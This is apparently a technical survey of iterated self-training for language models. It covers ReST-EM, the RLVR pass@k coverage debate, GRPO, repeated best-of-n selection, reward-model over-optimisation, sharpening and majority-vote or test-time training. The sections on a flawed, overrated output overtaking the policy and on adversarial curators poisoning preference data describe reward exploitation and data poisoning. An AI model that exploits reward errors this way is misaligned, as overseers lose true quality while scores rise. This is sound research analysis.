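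Other ways of transforming the rewards can change which policy is best. Štrupl and colleagues show that an earlier claim to the contrary was wrong. A threshold like the one in ReST has this problem when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always earns 0.6 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only the second action's rewards of 1, although that action averages 0.5. Translation avoids this problem because a given translation always gets the same score.

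A language model formally meets the condition on the starting policy, since it normally gives every text some probability. Exact updates would eventually find a correct solution even if the model initially gave it a probability of one in a billion, but a method that draws 32 samples would almost certainly miss it.

### Where the gains stopped on MATH and APPS

The largest model, PaLM 2-L, made most of its gains on MATH in the first round. Its accuracy on unseen problems was 41 per cent after the second round and 41.9 per cent after the third. Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many samples per problem, which reached 40.3 per cent. Later rounds therefore seem to improve accuracy more than a larger first batch does, though the difference is only 1.6 points. Over all rounds, PaLM 2-L gained 6.34 points and the smaller PaLM 2-S gained 5.94.

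On APPS, most of the gain again came in the first round, and the second round lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval. But accuracy on the training problems rose steadily for both MATH and APPS. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted a small set of problems, and that APPS suffered more because it has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

This explanation fits the growing gap between training and test accuracy, but Singh and colleagues didn't repeat the APPS experiment with more problems. In a related test with a single round on MATH, training on 1,000 problems was enough for a significant gain, but training on 4,000 did slightly worse than training on 2,000. They attributed this reversal to random variation between training runs, but repeating the runs to check would have taken too many resources. The same variation could explain differences of about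 a point between rounds.

"Beyond Human Data" also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution for each of the same roughly 5,000 problems. The model improved more when trained on its own solutions. The researchers suspect this is because those solutions are closer to what it would naturally write.

### Does training extend what the base model can find?

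Higher accuracy can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves those it could already solve occasionally. One way to tell these apart is to measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. PaLM 2-L trained with ReST-EM beat the original model at every k tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a different pattern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses a checker's verdict as the reward in methods such as GRPO. They tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one sample per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva,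 a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

In one experiment they followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. These are the percentages solved:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, unseen problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
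| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on unseen ones, much as in ReST-EM. Most of the fall in pass@256 on unseen problems also came after step 150. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and models trained with three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model on unseen problems at k = 256. Training therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, but in the GRPO run the loss grew as the model kept training on the same problems.

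The trained models also solved fewer distinct problems. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of 51 programming problems, training added one problem to those solved and removed four.

A model that makes enough attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the correct answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it did so for five of the six that they could judge. Guessing explains little of the result in programming, because a solution has to pass all the tests.

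They conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. As evidence, they report that on the only two problems they checked, a base model gave its trained version's solutions about as high a probability as its own more typical ones. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k across the whole range of k. Their explanation is that there are too many possible texts to explore at random, so the pretrained model has to guide the sampling, and it rarely produces unfamiliar solutions that work.

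### How accuracy can rise while coverage shrinks

If training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 2 to 0.1 per cent, average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But the chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts falls from 99 to 23 per cent, so average pass@256 drops from nearly 100 to 61 per cent.

Exact success conditioning would never make a rare correct solution less likely, because it makes every correct text more likely. But when a batch contains no correct solution to a hard problem, updates from easier problems still change the shared network and can make the hard problem's rare correct solution less likely.

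Chance also reduces variety among correct solutions. Suppose two methods work equally well on a problem, and each round trains the policy to use them in the same proportions as the ten solutions it keeps. One round might keep six of one kind and four of the other, and the next round starts from those proportions. At first, two fresh samples use different methods half the time. On average, this figure falls by a tenth per round, to about 17 per cent after ten rounds, and eventually one method disappears. With 100 kept solutions, it would still be about 45 per cent after ten rounds. Restarting from the base model doesn't prevent this drift, because the latest policy still generates the training data.

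Yue and colleagues tried to restore variety by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still did better at large k. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of eight also helped slightly. A KL penalty that kept the policy near its starting point made pass@128 much worse.

### Training on failures as well as successes

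GRPO trains on wrong solutions as well as correct ones, whereas ReST-EM discards the wrong ones. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing GRPO and PPO with RAFT, which, like ReST-EM, trains only on correct samples. RAFT performed competitively with both.

GRPO gives each answer in a group a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For eight answers, the weights are:

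| Correct answers | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Filtering gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer 0, so without a cap it favours easy problems.

According to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, GRPO's main advantage comes from ignoring problems on which every answer is wrong, rather than from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Penalising these wrong answers would make them less likely without giving the model an example of what to write instead. The paper proposes Reinforce-Rej, which also drops problems on which every answer is right, and reports that the method makes training more stable.

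Filtering can do so well because subtracting the same constant from every reward for a question doesn't change the average direction of a small update. With many fresh samples, filtering would therefore move the policy in the same direction on that question as a method that also uses failures. The two differ when samples are few or when training takes many steps on one batch.

When there are few samples, training on failures as well as successes may help preserve variety. Suppose a policy uses correct method A with probability 0.2, correct method B with probability 0.1 and a wrong method with probability 0.7, and the batch contains no example of B. If training on successes raises A to 0.4 and the other two keep their ratio, B falls to 0.075. If training on failures instead lowers the wrong method to 0.5 and A and B keep their ratio, B rises to about 0.17.

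But wrong solutions also contain fluent language and correct steps, and penalising the whole text can make the model worse at producing both. *AGPO* (2026) treats correct and incorrect samples differently for this reason. Training on failures doesn't reliably protect coverage, since the GRPO run above used them and still lost the ability to solve some problems. ReST-EM, which ignored failures, kept its lead at every k tested. The two experiments used different models, problems and amounts of training, so they don't show which approach preserves more coverage.

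### The dispute in late 2026

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues. It reports that much longer reinforcement learning finds strategies that the base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. Even with longer training, performance eventually stops improving, and NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, presents its successor, BroRL, as a way past that point. BroRL draws more samples per problem, which gives rare solutions a better chance of entering the training data.

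*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both sides could be right. It tracked individual problems through training and recorded whether the model could solve each within 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve at the start but lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

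In a second experiment, the same study trained only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on those with more successes could lower it. A problem with no successes may still be solvable, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of solving it on each attempt fails all eight about two thirds of the time.

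*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a method that tries to preserve the model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage comes from not losing these problems. According to the paper, this preserves existing coverage, but extending coverage requires something more, such as search, tools or solutions from another model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can extend coverage to problems for which the model never produces a correct sample.

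The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 60-step solution about once in 650,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 22. Training on shorter problems could produce that improvement and make the long problem solvable within 256 samples, without teaching the model any new kind of step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training mainly refines existing abilities, finding that RLVR changes the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

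The evidence now supports a weaker claim than the one Yue and colleagues made. Standard training on a fixed set of problems often makes a model more reliable but causes it to lose some rare solutions. It can also enable the model to solve problems that the base model failed in hundreds of attempts. It is harder to tell whether those solutions were absent from the base model or just very rare, because a solution with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear in 256 samples.

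## Repeated best-of-n selection by a reward model

A checker gives every correct answer the same score, so filtering removes nothing once a model always answers correctly. Many tasks, such as summarising an article or holding a conversation, have no checker, so developers use a reward model instead. A reward model rarely gives two outputs the same score, so each round still selects some outputs over others. Repeated selection keeps moving the policy towards the outputs that the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake.

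### What one round does to the policy

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws in best-of-n score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Suppose a policy can produce three outputs, which the reward model ranks from worst to best, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Best-of-4 selection changes these probabilities to 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. The reward model's scores affect the result only through the ranking, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't matter.

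Researchers often use the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one to judge how much of the old model's ability is likely to survive. For best-of-n, they long used the formula log n − (n−1)/n. The derivation uses each output's quantile u, the share of the old policy's outputs that score no higher. If no single output has much probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the old policy and has density n·u^(n−1) under best-of-n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density. Since log u averages −1/n under that density, the result is log n − (n−1)/n, or 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64.

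Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is about 0.008. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts but can greatly overstate the divergence when a few short answers are likely.

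Best-of-n beats a single draw from the old policy at most n/(n+1) of the time. If there are no ties, each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the single draw wins one comparison in n+1 on average. The limit is 80 per cent for best-of-4 and 98.5 per cent for best-of-64.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n outputs for every one it returns. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to produce outputs like the selected ones in a single attempt. The simplest way to do this is supervised training on the selected outputs, as in ReST. This minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the policy, which encourages the policy to cover everything best-of-n might return and can spread its probability too widely. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction concentrates the policy on the outputs best-of-n is likely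 to select, but can make its outputs less varied. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summarization with n = 8. Equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-8 in both directions, and its summaries ranked much higher than those of a policy trained only on winners.

A larger n gives a better target but requires more samples, so Sessa and colleagues also repeated the process with n = 2 or n = 4. The policy learned to imitate best-of-n applied to an earlier copy of itself, called the anchor, which was replaced with the current policy every 1,000 training steps. The reward kept rising with this moving anchor, whereas with a fixed anchor it levelled off, sooner for smaller n.

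The practical version, J-BOND, needs only one output from the policy and two from the anchor for each prompt. It trains on the better of the two anchor outputs and penalises the policy's output if it scores below both. The anchor's weights are a moving average of the policy's. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train several of its Gemma 1.1 models. In experiments on Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty settings. But the same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so this comparison doesn't test whether the policy was exploiting that model's mistakes.

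### Three rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-64

After one exact round of best-of-n, the probability that an output scores no higher than y is F(y)^n. The next round raises this to the power n again, giving F(y)^(n²). With exact fitting and no ties, t rounds of best-of-n therefore equal one round of best-of-n^t:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Upper bound on KL divergence | Share of outputs from the original top 1% |
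|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | over 99.9% |

Each round draws only four outputs per training example but quadruples the equivalent n. A developer who would hesitate to use best-of-1,024 directly can therefore reach its equivalent in five rounds. Real training falls short because the policy fits the selected outputs imperfectly and small samples miss rare outputs.

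Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that the exact loop converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, as judged by the reward model. That policy produces only outputs with the highest score.

### Selectors who choose at random

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) studies repeated selection by judges who, like people, don't always choose the best candidate. Its main example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which may then be used to train later models.

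In one model of this process, a selector sees K candidates and chooses candidate x with probability e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^r over all K. With two candidates scored 1 and 0, the selector chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. The next policy reproduces the distribution of chosen outputs exactly.

The three-action example has the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and scores r = (0, 0, 1). With four candidates, one round raises the best output's probability from 0.2 to 0.33. Deterministic best-of-4 would raise it to 0.59. As K grows, the new policy approaches

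p₁(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(r(x)),

which gives the best output a probability of 0.40. Even a very large pool has a limited effect here, because a selector who chooses at random often passes over the best candidate.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest score among the outputs the starting policy can produce. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of e^r, so it disappears only when every output that the policy produces has the same score. A policy of that kind is a fixed point, whether the shared score is high or low. With many candidates, the exact gain is the variance divided by the current average of e^r. This is the formula that Ghosh and colleagues found for reweighting by returns, with e^r in place of the return.

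Repeating the many-candidate round t times gives

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(t·r(x)).

In the example, the best output's probability is 0.40 after one round, 0.65 after two and 0.83 after three. If the starting policy gives the highest-scoring outputs nonzero probability, repeated rounds make the policy converge to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Their relative probabilities stay the same, like the ratio of sound to lucky answers in STaR.

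### Why a fixed penalty weakens

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to maximise the average score r(x) minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy p₀. The solution is proportional to p₀(x)e^(r(x)/β). Each many-candidate round solves this problem with β = 1, but with the divergence measured from the policy at the start of that round. The policy after t rounds is the solution with β = 1/t and the divergence measured from the original policy. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore give the same policy as a single optimisation with β = 0.1.

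The penalty weakens even faster with deterministic best-of-n. Sessa and colleagues show that one round amounts to maximising a different score with a penalty of 1/(n−1). When each output has negligible probability, this score is the logarithm of the output's quantile. With repeated best-of-4, the penalty relative to the original policy is 1/3 after one round, 1/15 after two and 1/63 after three.

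Because of the logarithm, moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd counts as much as moving from the median to the very top. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to favour excellent ones. It also ignores the size of the scores, so an output with a very high score gains only its place in the ranking. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties together make the policy less likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model. But if a mistake ranks an output first, repeated selection will still favour it over everything else.

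### When the highest score is a mistake

Suppose that we add a flawed output to the example. It starts with a probability of 0.001, and the reward model scores it 1.2 although it is worthless. The good output starts at 0.2 with a score of 1, and the remaining outputs score 0. In many-candidate selection, the probabilities change as follows:

| Rounds | Good output | Flawed output | Average score |
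|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.977 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.786 | 0.214 | 1.04 |
| 27 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 1.19 |

The ratio of the flawed output's probability to the good one's starts at 1 to 200 and grows by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, each round, so it passes 1 at round 27. The policy's true quality peaks at round 7, while the average score rises throughout. The score tracks quality for the first few rounds because most of the gain comes from eliminating poor outputs. Once those are almost gone, the reward model's error determines which of the remaining outputs becomes most likely.

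Deterministic best-of-4 gives the flawed output 64 per cent of the probability after only five rounds. The size of the scoring error doesn't matter here, because a score of 1.001 would also rank the flawed output first.

A fixed reward model makes the same errors in every round, so they don't cancel out as fresh noise in a tree search's values can. If the policy produces an overrated output with probability 0.001, four samples for a prompt will usually miss it, so a small experiment may avoid the problem. But some errors affect nearly every prompt. Reward models often favour long answers, for example, and selection can find longer answers in almost any batch.

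### Unequal classes in generated images

Selection can also distort a policy even when no individual output looks like a mistake. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images split equally among ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 that the random selection rule chose.

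In one experiment, the reward was an image classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane. As expected, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class. Although this reward didn't specify a class, the class proportions became more unequal each round. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so repeated selection favoured those classes.

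The average reward rose throughout, so someone watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the runs three times, and the results varied little. The generator and its images are small, but the explanation applies to any score whose average differs between groups of outputs.

### Mixing in the original data

The class proportions stayed roughly equal when original images made up two thirds of the training data. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off. If α is the share of original data, each round gives

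p_{t+1} = α p₀ + (1−α) × (the distribution of selected outputs).

Every output then keeps at least a fraction α of its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r stays above its starting value. If α is greater than (K−1)/K, the KL divergence from the original policy has an upper bound that holds however many rounds follow. With four candidates, this bound requires original data to make up more than 75 per cent of the total. At 90 per cent, the divergence never exceeds 0.41.

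*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the policy also converges to a single fixed point under the same condition. With four candidates and 90 per cent original data, each round cuts the distance to this fixed point by at least 60 per cent. For a finite number of candidates, it is not known whether the policy always converges with less original data. In the limit of many candidates, any positive share of original data is enough, provided the original policy gives some probability to the highest-scoring outputs.

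Convergence doesn't mean that the fixed point is good. Applied to the example with the flawed output, the formula that Zhao and colleagues derive for many candidates gives these final probabilities:

| Original data | Good output | Flawed output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Ten per cent original data is too little because selection increases the flawed output's probability faster than the original data dilutes it. When the good output is common and the flawed one is rare, each round multiplies the flawed output's probability by about 1.19. With 50 per cent original data, the factor is about 0.94, so the flawed output stays rare. But the good output also stays at 0.43, far below the 0.977 it reached at round 7 without original data. In this example, stopping at the right time would be better than mixing, but a developer would need a measure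 of true quality to know when to stop.

Yang and colleagues analyse a different mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of pooling the data. The loop again converges, but this kind of anchor can fail completely. Suppose a good output starts at a probability of 0.2, all other outputs are equally bad, and each round uses best-of-2. If the original policy has half the weight, the good output settles at 0.4. If it has a quarter of the weight, the good output's probability rises to 1, as it would with no anchor. This is harmless when the highest-scoring output is good, but a flawed output with the highest score would take over in the same way.

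### Selectors who disagree or cheat

So far, all selectors have agreed on each output's score. Zhao and colleagues let the scores vary at random to represent differences between people. Without original data, the policy then converges to the outputs with the highest average of e^r, which can favour a divisive output over one that everybody likes. If half the selectors score an output 2 and the other half score it 0, the average of e^r is 4.19. An output that everyone scores 1.2 has an average of only 3.32, so the policy favours the divisive output even though its average score is only 1. However, their model draws the variation separately for each candidate, whereas a real person would judge all the candidates by the same taste.

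Zhao and colleagues also show that without original data, a tiny change in the scores can completely change the limit. If two outputs tie for the top score and an error adds 0.01 to the score of one, that output eventually gets all the probability, though its probability relative to the other takes about 69 rounds to double. With enough original data, a small scoring error changes the limit only slightly.

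Some selectors may deliberately choose badly, as when a company pays users to make poor choices on a competitor's service (Wei and Zhang, 2025, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*). Honest selectors still raise the average of e^r in proportion to its variance. The effect of dishonest selectors depends on the covariance between their scores and the honest selectors' scores. The policy still improves if this covariance is positive, but if it is negative, the guarantee fails and the average may fall. In the original three-action example with many candidates, if a fifth of the selectors always choose a bad output, the probability of the good output settles at 0.68 instead of 1.

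Wei and Zhang tested a more damaging attack on CIFAR-10. Users preferred the classes in a fixed order, with aeroplanes first and trucks last. The attacker reversed 20 per cent of the comparisons used to train a reward model, choosing those that would do the most harm. Over repeated rounds, the generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least preferred classes. When the attacker reversed 20 per cent at random, the generator still produced a reasonable number of aeroplanes and cars, although results varied considerably between runs.

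The attack didn't noticeably reduce image quality, so inspecting the images one at a time would not have revealed it. Adding original images moved the class proportions back towards those of the original dataset, but not towards the users' preferences. Original data limits how far selection can move the policy, but it contains no information about which outputs people prefer.

### Refreshing the reward model

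Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality levels off or falls. The second Grow step in the ReST translation experiments showed signs of this, probably because the reward model was scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on.

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model in every round. In the example with the flawed output, about two of 1,000 pairs drawn from the original policy would contain it. By round 7, about 40 would, enough for a reward model to learn that the output is bad. Over-optimisation therefore helps to expose the error by making the flawed output more common. Like DAgger, this method collects labels in the situations that the learner's own behaviour creates.

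Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this remedy over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model to follow instructions, using reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In place of human judges, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons for 1,000 instructions per round and measured the true quality of the results. Most versions of the experiment had eight runs.

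Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round as the small reward models came to agree better with the large one. For most versions, the gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every version after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The example suggests why. By round 7, poor outputs make up less than half a per cent of the total, so a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons would have little evidence that they are bad, and the policy could return to producing them. Keeping all the data avoids this, but training the reward model takes more computation with every round.

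Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy. Restarting each round from the original model was robust, but it limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the latest policy, or from a blend of earlier policies, often failed to undo over-optimisation from the early rounds. When training continues from the latest policy, the KL penalty is also measured from that policy, so the policy can drift further from the original model, as it can in repeated selection. A better reward model can stop rewarding a bad habit, but the policy must still produce alternatives before training can favour them.

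Another remedy is to combine several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If one model scores the flawed output 1.2 and another scores it 0.6, taking the lowest score ranks it below a good output that both score 1. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Wolf and colleagues tried both methods on the reward models from successive rounds, but pooling the comparisons made a larger difference.

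These experiments may understate the problem. The judge was a reward model, so any mistake it shared with the smaller reward models would count as true quality. The models were also far smaller than those in current use. Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the policy's size doesn't change the shape of the over-optimisation curve, but that result also came from experiments with a simulated judge. With human judges, every refresh would require new comparisons, and people can also overrate long or confident-sounding answers.

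## Models that select among their own answers by their own judgement

Refreshing a reward model takes new judgements from people or from a stronger model. In some methods, the language model instead ranks its own answers and trains on the ones it ranks highest, without any outside judgements. Accuracy can still rise, because a model often recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. But if it ranks a wrong answer highest, nothing in the training loop corrects the error.

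### The model's own probability as the score

A model that trains only on its own output receives no new information, so it isn't obvious why this should help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the model already contains useful information that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. A finished response's probability is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but finding the most probable response is much harder because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. If more probable responses tend to be better, searching for them improves the model's answers without adding any knowledge.

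For example, suppose a response begins with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. After A, the model spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, picks A and produces a response with probability 0.06. The most probable whole response begins with B and has probability 0.36. Ten random samples will include it about 99 per cent of the time, and comparing the samples' probabilities will identify it.

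Huang, Block and colleagues call training of this kind sharpening. In its simplest form, the model draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest log π(y|x), and trains on it. This is best-of-N sampling with the model's own log-probability as the reward. Training can stop once the most probable response has a probability above one half, because greedy decoding is then certain to find it.

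The number of samples this takes depends on coverage. Let y* be the most probable response to a prompt x. The coverage coefficient C is the average of 1/π(y*|x) over all prompts. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Training on the best of N comes close to this limit. If y* has a probability of 0.05 on every prompt, C is 20, and 59 samples will include y* 95 per cent of the time. If y* has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C is 501, so a minority of difficult prompts can account for most of the samples needed. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can avoid the dependence on C, but only if the model has enough structure that some responses give information about the probabilities of others.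 Their worked example is a linear model.

The theory covers one round of training, but its formulas also show what repeated rounds would do. With a KL penalty of weight β, the exact solution raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. For β = 1, each round squares the probabilities. The three-action example, with the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the action values (0, 0, 1), then goes as follows:

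| Rounds | Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.87, 0.11, 0.02) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (0.98, 0.02, 0.001) | 0.001 |

Sharpening never changes how the responses rank by probability, so it ends at the one that was most likely under the starting model, which is worthless in this example.

### Choosing among 50 samples

Whether sharpening helps a given starting model therefore has to be tested. Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven language models on school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles, and university questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of up to 256 questions per task, they drew 50 responses and kept the most probable one.

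In every combination of model and task, letting the model select among its own answers was more accurate than taking a single random sample. Greedy decoding was a harder baseline, which every model beat on at least one task, but not on all of them. In all cases, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, as sharpening requires. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

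More samples sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was a weak starting model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that each token lowers a response's probability, so the most probable response in a larger pool is more likely to be a short one that skips the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length generally gave larger gains, as did voting among the final answers.

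The researchers trained two models on the selected responses to see whether a model could learn the improvement. Compared with greedy decoding by the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose in relative terms by 19 per cent on competition mathematics, 12 per cent on logic puzzles and 2 per cent on school mathematics. Mistral-7B's rose by 9 per cent on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of nearly 6. These figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task where selection had already worked well and reported the best point in each training run.

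### Majority voting as a target

Many different texts can lead to the same answer. The probability of a single text doesn't account for this, but a majority vote over sampled answers adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of voting for language models and suggested using it to produce training data.

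In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a 540-billion-parameter model write 32 rationales for each question. They then trained the model on every rationale that ended in the most common answer, without consulting the correct answers. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, voting (taking the most common answer) had already raised the original model's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. After training, voting reached 82.1 per cent. Across the tasks, a single rationale from the trained model did about as well as voting had done before training.

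The method worked partly because the model's confidence was informative. Huang, Gu and colleagues found that an answer with many votes was much more likely to be right than one with few. Wrong winners also tend to contribute less training data, because a winning answer supplies one rationale for each of its votes, out of a possible 32.

But training on the vote changes the confidence that made the vote useful. Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions the commonest answer is right and has a probability of 0.5. On the other 30 per cent, the commonest answer is wrong, with a probability of 0.4, while the right answer has 0.3. The remaining probability is scattered over many rare answers. If each round takes enough samples for the commonest answer to win, and training moves the model towards the winner, the results are as follows:

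| | Starting model | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 44% | 70% |
| Accuracy of a vote among many samples | 70% | 70% |
| Questions with a right answer among ten samples | 99% | 70% |
| Average share of samples giving the commonest answer | 47% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 26 points, but only to what voting could already achieve. On the second group of questions, the model stops producing the right answer, so drawing more samples no longer helps. The last row shows that the model has also become overconfident. It answers each question the same way every time, including the 30 per cent that it gets wrong, so the consistency of its answers no longer helps to tell right ones from wrong ones.

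Taking more samples doesn't solve this. On the second group at the start, the right answer would win about one vote in six by chance with 64 samples, and would never win with unlimited samples. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources of error: chance variation from limited sampling, and bias, which occurs when the model's most common answer is wrong. Their method updates cautiously where the vote is close, which reduces the harm from chance variation. They point out that, in general, a learner can't detect the bias without outside information.

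### Training on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) turns the vote into a reward and applies it repeatedly. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 answers to each test question without seeing the solutions. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the answers.

Training on votes raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already trained for mathematics, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. On MATH-500, training on votes did nearly as well as training on the true answers.

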